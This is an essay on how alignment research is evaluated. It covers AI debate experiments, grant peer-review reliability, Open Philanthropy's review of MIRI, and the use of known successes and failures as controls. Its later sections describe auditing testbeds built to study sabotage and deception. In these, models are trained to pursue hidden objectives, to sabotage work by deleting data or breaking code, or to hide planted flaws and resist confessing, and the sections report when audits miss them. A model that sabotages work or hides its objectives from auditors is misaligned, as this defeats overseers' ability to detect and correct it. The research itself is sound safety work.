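*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) widened the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but it did not beat giving the judge the article. On the other tasks, where judge and debaters had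 the same information, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

| Experiment | Debaters | Could the judge see the source? | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | Yes, for 90 seconds | 71.7% | 73.3% (quotations only) |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | Yes, for up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% (quotations only) |
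| Michael and colleagues | People | No | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | No | 78% | 80% (consultancy) |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | No | 88% | 78% (consultancy) |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | GPT-4-Turbo | No | 76% | 54% (consultancy) |

### Whether the early verdict was wrong

Michael and colleagues attribute their better result to longer debates, questions from the judge, and a larger gap in knowledge between judge and debaters. Later experiments make the length and the questions look less important. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges did equally well after one turn and after two.

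That leaves the knowledge gap as the most likely explanation, along with the debaters' skill and the choice of comparison. Judges who can search the story themselves have less need for someone to argue about it. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments add anything to good quotations, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed advisers are better than one unreliable adviser, so their answers can both be correct. In Michael and colleagues' study, advisers quoted more of the story in consultancy than in debate (5.8% against 3.5%), so the advantage of debate didn't come from showing the judge more text.

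Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. Human advisers who argued for a wrong answer left the judge right only 60% of the time. Since the average was 74%, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer. Suppose the adviser were right in 90% of cases instead of half:

accuracy = 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 85%

That is slightly better than the 84% for debate, assuming judges would treat the adviser the same way. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. But people want to use debate precisely when they can't trust the adviser. If the adviser is arguing for a wrong answer, 84% is much better than 60%.

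The 2022 studies therefore seem to have reached the right conclusion about a narrow use of debate. They had some features of an implementation failure, since the first left out rebuttals, which the original proposal relied on. But the writers' arguments were good, with the team rating them above 7 out of 10 on average in the second study, and later results suggest that more rebuttals would not have changed much. It would be an evaluation failure to conclude from the two titles alone that debate can't help anyone supervise AI. Parrish and colleagues warned in the first paper that it was not strong evidence against debate in general.

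### Where debate stands now

More recent work has examined when debate helps. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play* added a fairer comparison, in which the judge reads arguments for opposite answers from two advisers who don't reply to each other. On harder questions, judges were right 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with two advisers and 65.7% with debate. On easier questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Reading both sides accounted for more than half of the gain on hard questions and nearly all of it on easy ones.

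Debate may also help people who start with firm opinions, a group Michael and colleagues had not tested. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after an AI debate or consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream prior beliefs, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. These drops are worrying because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

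In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) returned to the harder case in which the judge has all the information. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The judge's score measured how well it identified both right and wrong solutions, so it could not score well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message.

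Elasky and colleagues trace the split to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither condition held for the two pairs that failed to improve. In one pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one.

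This explanation is plausible but has little data behind it. A measurement unrelated to the results would still have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful pairs above the other two. Elasky and colleagues also considered at least two other measurements that did not predict which pairs succeeded, which makes a chance match more likely. They describe their rule as a hypothesis. The gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. For one pair, it fell from 14 points to 7 with a simpler prompt.

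If the rule holds up, funders can use it to tell whether a test is premature. Before judging debate on its results, they could measure whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the claims it is given. If either condition fails, a disappointing score shows only that these models weren't ready to debate in that setting.

It also helps to run the same test with weaker and stronger debaters. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found a similar but smaller benefit from stronger debaters. Researchers have more reason to continue with a method whose mediocre score rises with the debaters' skill than with one whose score stays flat.

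Debate is still some way from its supporters' main goal, which is to train systems on questions that nobody can easily check, such as whether a research plan is any good. These experiments mostly test whether a judge picks the right answer when the experimenters already know it, and Elasky and colleagues caution that their results don't show debate would work for such training.

### Goals with a deadline

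Few alignment programs have set a public deadline. The best-known exception is OpenAI's Superalignment team. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that the team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team published early work on training strong models with labels from weaker ones, but in May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power.

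The team had used less than a quarter of its four years, so the outcome is almost no evidence of whether its ideas were right. If the shortage of computing power held the work back, that was an implementation failure. Even if the team had survived until July 2027, people would probably have argued about whether it had succeeded, because OpenAI had set a deadline but no test for success, whereas DARPA's speech program at least had numbers to argue about.

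Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that the British research agency ARIA launched in 2024, had a more concrete aim. It set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical models of the world to check what other AI systems do and give a measurable guarantee of safety. It should be easier to tell whether someone has built a gatekeeper than whether they have solved alignment. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the world behind it, and a team could meet the goal by choosing a very simple setting, much as Harpy met its targets with a very simple grammar. Funders should decide in advance how complicated the setting has to be, and have outsiders choose some of the test cases.

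## Checking the reviewers: how funders judge alignment agendas

Some alignment agendas produce nothing that can be scored on a benchmark, and deadlines only show whether the papers arrived on time, so the funder has to ask experts to read the work. The experts give their opinion of what the team has done so far and a guess about where it will lead. Before acting on that opinion, a funder should find out whether other experts would have agreed, and whether anyone was in a position to judge.

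### What reviewers can check

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, researchers try to improve a number. Ordinary science is less clear-cut, but experiments settle many of its disputes. Mathematicians can check each other's proofs. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and they never get to see the answer. He considers the human record of judging such work weak, because experts disagree for so long.

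Alignment research includes all of these. A test of whether a training method reduces false statements is ordinary science. An argument about which threats from future AI systems matter most is conceptual. Work can also move from one kind to the other. Carlsmith counts the 2018 proposal for AI debate as conceptual, although researchers have since run the experiments described in the previous section. A test helps only if it is available by the time someone has to judge the work, which for a funder means before the next grant.

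Reviewers can verify a paper's proof, but they have to rely on their own judgment about whether the theorem will ever help anyone build a safe AI system.

### How far reviewers agree

Most of the evidence on reviewers comes from medicine and computer science. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The reviewers didn't agree about the applications' quality in either their scores or their written critiques. The outcome depended more on who read an application than on what it proposed. Each reviewer was self-consistent, but Hamilton (2018) reported in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses they found into a score.

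Averaging several reviewers helps. The reliability of one reviewer, r, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects consistent differences between proposals. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviewers:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.2, the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.43, and the average from eight has a reliability of 1.6 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.67. A reliability of 0.43 means that the average scores from two separate panels of three would correlate at about 0.43.

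Real reviewers can be less reliable than that. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analyzed the scores that 412 scientists gave to 48 NIH proposals. They estimated that three reviewers have a combined reliability of 0.2 and that reaching 0.5 takes 12. Each figure implies that a single reviewer's reliability is about 0.08.

These estimates are probably too low for a typical pool of applications, because every proposal in both NIH studies eventually won funding. Reliability depends on how much the proposals differ:

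reliability of one reviewer = variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance of reviewers' errors)

If the variance in proposal quality is 1 and the variance in reviewer error is 4, the reliability is 0.2. Adding some hopeless proposals might raise the variance in quality to 4 and the reliability to 0.5, without any reviewer getting better. But the lower figure is the relevant one for a funder choosing among several respectable agendas.

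Reviewer agreement varies among other funders. According to *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, average ratings had reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.37 in nine programs at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement in a European Union scheme that usually gave each proposal three reviewers. This may be partly because most proposals scored well, and reviewers who all give high marks will appear to agree.

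Reviewers' disagreements also affect final decisions. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement about 35.1%. In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

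A rejection in 2021 was therefore weak evidence. A committee accepted about 23% of papers overall, and 15% of those the other committee rejected. The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One picked 29 for special presentations and the other picked 25, with only three in common. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.59. With three or four reviewers on each committee, the Spearman-Brown formula implies a reliability of roughly 0.3 for one reviewer, which is higher than at the NIH but still low.

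A funder that can't review everything twice may be able to use the scores it already has to estimate how noisy its reviews are. *The Review Lottery* (2026) did this for ICLR, another machine learning conference. Its simulated committees of three disagreed at a rate that matched the rate at NeurIPS in 2021.

Getting reviewers to agree in the first place is harder. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most links between disagreement and factors such as experience, expertise and research area were weak. Discussion can create agreement without making the verdict more reliable. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) found that agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement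 between panels was −0.05, so the consensus depended on which panel reviewed the application. Funders should collect scores before reviewers meet and treat a panel's agreement after discussion as roughly one opinion.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

Reliability only measures agreement, and reviewers who share a bias can agree and be wrong. Suppose the true quality of proposals adds 1 to the variance of reviewers' scores, a shared taste for certain topics adds another 1, and each reviewer's individual errors add 8. The reviewers share 2 of the total variance of 10, so the reliability of one reviewer is 0.2, as before. As the funder adds reviewers, the individual errors average out and the reliability approaches 1, but half of the remaining variation still comes from the shared taste.

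Unusual work may suffer from a bias of this kind. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl randomly assigned 142 researchers to score 150 medical research proposals, collecting 2,130 scores. Highly novel proposals got lower scores, and reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. Because assignment was random, the lower scores for novel proposals can't come from skeptics choosing to review the strangest ones. They could still reflect good judgment, since novel ideas may fail more often, and the experiment did not test which proposals would have worked.

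Ideally, funders would compare reviewers' scores with later results. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reported a weak relationship between the two among funded NIH grants. Rejected proposals produce no results to count, so reviewers may still be good at removing bad proposals even if they rank the rest poorly.

Reviewers who find the work hard to judge may judge the people instead. In Forscher and colleagues' data, the investigator criterion had the highest reliability, at about 0.3 with three reviewers. They suggest that reviewers can easily count someone's previous grants and publications. Agreement based on such counts is little help in a new field whose researchers have no conventional record.

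### Open Philanthropy reviews an agenda

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, published a detailed account of how it had reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a nonprofit founded in 2000, had turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its Agent Foundations agenda used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI hoped that people who understood reasoning in principle could design reliable advanced AI systems.

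MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, favoring newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Four were about logical uncertainty, which is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to work out. For example, the digit of π at a very distant position is fixed, so standard probability theory gives "it is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1. Someone who can't calculate it would more sensibly say 1 in 10. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

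Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the first four papers. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was unpublished, and MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole agenda. Finally, staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

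They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research. Reviewers mostly found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that MIRI's total output was about what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

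The individual reviews differed more than this summary implies. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer admired the paper on self-reference and guessed that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. One adviser thought that paper was about as promising as other safety research. Another considered it less promising than usual, but also the most impressive MIRI work they knew. The adviser who reviewed the paper *Inductive Coherence* thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result.

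Twelve reviewers with a reliability of 0.2 each would have a combined reliability of 0.75 if they judged the same thing independently. Open Philanthropy's reviewers read different papers, and the advisers talked for a day before settling on a view, so the real figure was probably lower.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, and saw a case for any annual amount from zero to $1.5 million. Its reasons for giving something included doubts about its own assessment, MIRI's early role in drawing attention to the alignment problem, the hope of bringing more researchers into the field, and the time MIRI staff had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date. Someone who knew only the amount could have taken it as either an endorsement or a rejection of the research.

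### Predictions made before the reviews

Before the reviews began, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, sent Open Philanthropy his estimates of the chance that an outside reviewer would think each paper good, "meh" or bad. He included these predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
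| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (self-reference) | 10% | 65% | 25% | The one outside reviewer was impressed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was very impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | 57% | 35% | One doubted the proofs, and the other thought it added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |

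MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, their reaction was weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* would be unimpressed 80% of the time if the paper was real progress, which fits Soares's figures, and 95% of the time if it wasn't. A funder who started with a 30% chance of real progress should lower that estimate only to about 27% after one unimpressed review.

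MIRI had an interest in discounting bad reviews, but it made the prediction in advance, and Soares also said he would be surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. The outside reviewers did turn out to be useful on the part of the work that experts can check. One found gaps in the main proof of *Asymptotic Convergence* and wrote that its validity could not be established, though the reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications.

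Reviewing the papers one at a time was a more serious weakness. Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was very compelling alone. *Inductive Coherence* gave a way to respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of two incompatible statements never add up to more than 1, while *Asymptotic Convergence* gave a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit of π appears. MIRI was interested because the simple methods for doing these two things seemed incompatible, and its attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. One adviser noticed the conflict between the two methods and thought it might lead to something useful, but wasn't very optimistic.

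The main disagreement was about relevance. Soares accepted that people probably wouldn't have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. But he thought aligning those systems without that understanding would be much harder than the advisers expected, and that basic research had a better chance than they thought of changing which kind of AI came first. This was a conceptual disagreement about systems nobody had built, so neither a correct proof nor a larger panel could have resolved it.

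### What changed by 2017

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. A reasoner meets its standard if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Such a reasoner learns to give sensible probabilities to many statements long before anyone proves them.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times its previous annual support. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* credits much of the change to a machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. The researcher had an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic. It had also made more grants in the field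 by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

An enthusiastic review should count for less when the funder has asked many people. If 12 experts each had a 10% chance of loving a worthless result, there would be a 72% chance that at least one loved it. Open Philanthropy remained skeptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but after the review it saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One well-qualified reviewer's enthusiasm is better evidence for that fairly modest claim than for the claim that the research will probably work. That year, the program officer who had spent 100 hours on the agenda estimated about a 10% chance that it would significantly help, even if it reached maturity.

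The 2016 review may therefore have missed some progress, since the result that later impressed an outsider was the one the reviewers had scrutinized least. But Open Philanthropy had listed that result among its uncertainties, and it made the second grant without reversing its view that other research looked more promising.

MIRI later changed direction. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that progress had been far too slow to prevent disaster. It still supported some alignment research, but now thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. It therefore planned to focus on informing policymakers and the public.

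The Agent Foundations team left MIRI in mid-2024 to continue its work independently. An employee, speaking personally in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that shaped later discussions of agency.

These views are compatible. Research can be good and still arrive too late, so MIRI's change of direction doesn't show that the theory behind the agenda was wrong. The rise of deep learning is more relevant to the 2016 verdict. The advisers expected the agenda to be least useful if deep learning produced the leading AI systems, and it has produced all of them since then. Whether anyone can align such systems without the understanding MIRI wanted is still an open question.

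### When a field succeeds by other methods

A field's later success doesn't prove that a funder was wrong to abandon it. Machine translation is an example. In 1964 the US agencies funding this research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Most of the projects translated Russian scientific texts using hand-written dictionaries and grammatical rules. ALPAC reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and it saw no prospect of useful results soon. It recommended supporting tools for human translators and basic research on language instead. American funding for machine translation then mostly stopped for more than a decade.

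Machine translation is now good enough for millions of people to use every day, but modern systems work differently from those of the 1960s. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers had a computer compare English and French versions of Canadian parliamentary debates and estimate which words corresponded. Neural networks, which also learn from translated text, replaced these statistical methods in the 2010s. Both needed computers and digital text that nobody had in 1966. Their success shows that useful machine translation was possible, but not that the projects ALPAC criticized would have achieved it with more money.

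Systran is better evidence against ALPAC. Its creator, Peter Toma, had worked on one of the early projects, and his system also relied on handwritten rules. The US Air Force began using it in 1970, and the European Commission adopted it later that decade. Its translations were rough, but readers could use them to learn what a document was about. ALPAC seems to have underestimated the value of rough translations, but it was right that the approach was nowhere near replacing translators.

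Supporters of Agent Foundations would need evidence like Systran. If a mathematical theory of reasoning proves essential to alignment, it will count in favor of MIRI's work only if it builds on that work or if MIRI's methods would have led to it. Even if someone aligns advanced AI by other means, MIRI's agenda might also have worked.

### How funders could check their reviewers

A funder can learn how good its reviewers are by going back to old grants. Open Philanthropy did some of this early on, after contributing $1,186,000 in 2015 to a grant competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. In a retrospective, Open Philanthropy (2017) asked whether its involvement had the effects it expected, which projects it had been responsible for funding, and what those projects had achieved. The projects had been running for only a year and a half,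 which is early for judging conceptual work.

Detailed public retrospectives of this kind from alignment funders are hard to find for 2025 and 2026. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether these funders' reviewers predict success any better than the NIH's do.

Reviewers could make such comparisons easier by predicting specific events, as Soares did. For the invented agenda, a reviewer might give a 30% chance that another group will be using the warnings within two years. The funder can later compare the predictions with what happened. It also needs to fund some proposals that its reviewers disliked, to learn which of them would have worked. Forscher and colleagues mention a lottery among all proposals that meet a basic standard. A funder could try this with a small part of its budget and check whether the winners its reviewers had rated highly did better than the other winners.

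## Testing the evaluation on known successes and known failures

A funder can test an evaluation by running it on cases where the right verdict is already known. This is much faster than funding proposals that reviewers disliked, which takes several years to show how good the reviewers are. The known cases can be positive controls, which are successes the evaluation should detect, or negative controls, which contain no success and which it should not classify as successes.

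The invented foundation could have tested its 1,000 questions this way before the program began. Its staff could have used the answer key to add a warning by hand to each of the model's 400 wrong answers. No training could have placed the warnings better, but the test would still have counted 400 wrong answers. This check would have taken an afternoon and shown that the test could not detect this kind of success.

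The staff might then have changed the scoring to ignore wrong answers that have a warning. That score passes the positive control but fails a negative one. If the staff attach 400 warnings at random, about 160 of them land on wrong answers, so the count of wrong answers falls from 400 to about 240 even though the warnings carry no information. A better score is the error rate among answers without a warning, which is 0% when the warnings are perfect and still about 40% when they are random.

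Interpretability researchers use a similar negative control when they compare sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, with random baselines. Researchers can also build negative controls specifically to fool a test. *Making progress bars for Alignment*, a call for a hackathon run by the group AI-Plans, asked participants to make models that score highly on a safety benchmark without having the values it was meant to detect.

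### Estimating the two error rates

One control of each kind can expose a broken evaluation, but it takes many to estimate how often a working one makes mistakes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Gather known successes and known failures that are about as hard to judge as the agendas under review.
2. Mix them with those agendas, without telling the assessors which cases are controls.
3. Count how many of the successes the evaluation detects and how many of the failures it credits.
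4. Decide whether both rates are good enough, and only then read the verdicts on the agendas.

The controls need to be chosen before anyone sees the verdict, because people who have seen a disappointing verdict can look for controls that discredit the evaluation. If the funder changes the evaluation in response to the controls, it needs new controls, because it has tuned the evaluation to the old ones.

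Suppose an evaluation detects 12 of 20 known successes and credits 3 of 20 known failures. Its detection rate is 60%, so it misses 40% of successes, and its false-positive rate is 15%. With so few controls, both figures are rough. For an observed rate p from n controls, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is:

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

This gives a range of 39% to 78% for the detection rate and 5% to 36% for the false-positive rate, so the evaluation might miss anywhere from about one in five successes to three in five.

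If the two rates are taken at face value, a positive verdict is four times as likely for an agenda that works as for one that doesn't. For an agenda with a 30% chance of working, a positive verdict would raise that chance to 63% and a negative verdict would lower it to 17%. But the ratio of four could be anything from about 1.3 to 12, so the 63% could be anything from 36% to 84%. The 17% is less uncertain, ranging from 10% to 26%. To estimate the detection rate to within 10 percentage points, the funder would need about 90 known successes.

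The same rates help a funder interpret the results for a whole portfolio:

share that work = (share with positive verdicts − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If 24% of agendas get a positive verdict, the best estimate is that 20% of them work (0.09 ÷ 0.45). If only 15% get one, the funder has no evidence that any of them work, because failures alone would produce that many positive verdicts.

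These calculations assume that the controls resemble the agendas. That is doubtful for known successes, which tend to be obvious, since otherwise people would still be arguing about them. The evaluation therefore probably detects fewer than 60% of ordinary successes.

### Models with planted flaws

Hardly any alignment agendas are undisputed successes or failures, so a funder would struggle to find 20 of each. But researchers can create controls for a narrower kind of evaluation, the alignment audit, which investigates whether a model has hidden or unintended behaviors. They train a model to have a particular flaw, then ask investigators who don't know what the flaw is to find it. This model is called an auditing testbed. Since an audit looks for flaws, the flawed model is the positive control and a model without the flaw is the negative control.

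Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early testbed, a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to do whatever would be rated highly by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

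That exercise had one positive control and no negative control. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds to test a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. Two other models had no sabotage training. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in real audits had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs.

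He sorted all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. This is encouraging, but five models are too few to estimate error rates. Detecting all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and raising no false alarms on the two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%.

The controls were more informative about the automated part of the audit. On its own, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but its summaries omitted them, and its average scores obscured them because all five models behaved erratically in thousands of conversations. The researcher found the incriminating conversations by reading the highest-scoring ones himself.

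Treutlein and colleagues add that the agent would have succeeded alone if they had compared the saboteurs with the version of Claude that customers use, which behaved much better. That comparison would have been misleading because the two benign models also scored worse than the customer version. The agent would have seemed to detect sabotage when it was partly detecting the side effects of extra training. A negative control should therefore go through the same kind of process as the positive control and lack only the flaw.

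### A proposal to measure progress with testbeds

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Marks proposed that auditing researchers build tools to make an AI auditing agent succeed more often on a standard set of testbeds, and measure their progress by its success rate. Human investigators can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, but an agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can run it many times with and without a tool and compare the results.

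For example, "model diffing" techniques look for differences between two versions of a model. Their developers usually judge a technique by whether its output seems to match real differences. Marks would instead give the technique to an agent and measure whether the agent more often discovers, say, that training a model on insecure code has made the model misbehave in other ways.

He argued that other areas of machine learning have numbers that most researchers trust, such as how well a new design predicts text for a given amount of computing. Alignment researchers have to argue about whether debate or interpretability is paying off, and they defer to a few prominent people. They often learn whether a project went well only from how others receive the paper.

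Marks cautioned that the metric wasn't ready. There was only one high-quality testbed for open-ended audits, so his team had to develop and test its agents on the same model. Someone who knows the planted flaw can also unintentionally give the agent a hint, which helps a great deal because most of the work in an audit is guessing what to look for. Marks also worried about tools that work only on planted flaws. He suggested adding models whose problems became known after release, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users.

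Building testbeds takes a lot of work. Marks estimated that the hidden-objective model had taken 8 to 12 person-months, about 30% of which probably went into developing and checking a training technique. He thought he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months. At that rate, 20 positive controls would take 2.5 to 5 person-years.

### Whether a fixed test can recognize a large advance

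Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, strongly disagreed in the comments. He argued that the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to say in advance which problems it should solve. Predicting which puzzles in biology Darwin's theory would resolve, for example, was about as hard as inventing the theory. So a field that optimizes a metric chosen beforehand will favor small improvements within its existing ideas. Ngo considered a bad metric worse than none, and he thought the confusion Marks complained about was normal in a young science. He wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else rather than optimize a proxy someone else had chosen.

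Marks replied that a good way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945. He agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said he was proposing one particular metric, not metrics in general. He said Ngo's argument seemed to count against setting any concrete problem in advance, whether or not researchers could score it. Marks said that if Ngo thought auditing games were a bad problem, he should explain why.

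Ngo is right that a valuable theory can get a low score. A theory that changes how people think about misalignment might do nothing for an auditing agent for years, and controls can't measure how often the test would miss such theories, because nobody has a set of them to test. A high score is still meaningful, because a tool that lets an agent find realistic flaws it couldn't find before is useful whatever its theoretical depth.

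The history of science supports both sides. Physicists had measured the colors of light that hydrogen emits decades before Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom explained them, so solving a problem posed beforehand can confirm a large advance. But in 1890 it would have been hard to know that this puzzle deserved more attention than dozens of others. A funder could reasonably use testbeds to compare auditing tools but refuse to rank every alignment agenda by them.

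### Whether planted flaws resemble dangerous ones

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, liked the proposal but worried that the planted flaws would differ from the cases of misalignment that concern him most. Current models are bad at concealing such flaws, so investigators can often find them just by testing the models' behavior. He did not expect behavioral testing to work on the systems he fears. A tool might also help an AI agent by saving it effort but barely help a human, who could simply try harder.

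Fabien Roger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought building good test models was the hardest and most valuable part. He expected a given method to succeed either almost always or almost never on a given model, so he thought the useful work would be to build models whose flaws existing methods can't find, and to invent methods that find them. He cared much less about whether a tool raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. Marks agreed that the models were the important part, but he needed agents to make the tests repeatable, and he took their success rate more seriously as a continuous score than Roger did.

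*AuditBench* provides evidence on both views. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 flaws, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of one open model. They made 56 models by combining two ways of planting each flaw (training on example conversations or on documents describing the behavior) with two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. It found the flaw in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool.

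The average combines very different results for different types of model. On models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confessing, the best tool reached 86.6%. On those trained on conversations with the stronger protection, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A team that tested only on the first type could have reported excellent progress that did not hold on the second. This supports Greenblatt's concern. Natural flaws may be even harder to detect, because narrow training of this kind can leave traces that are easy to find.

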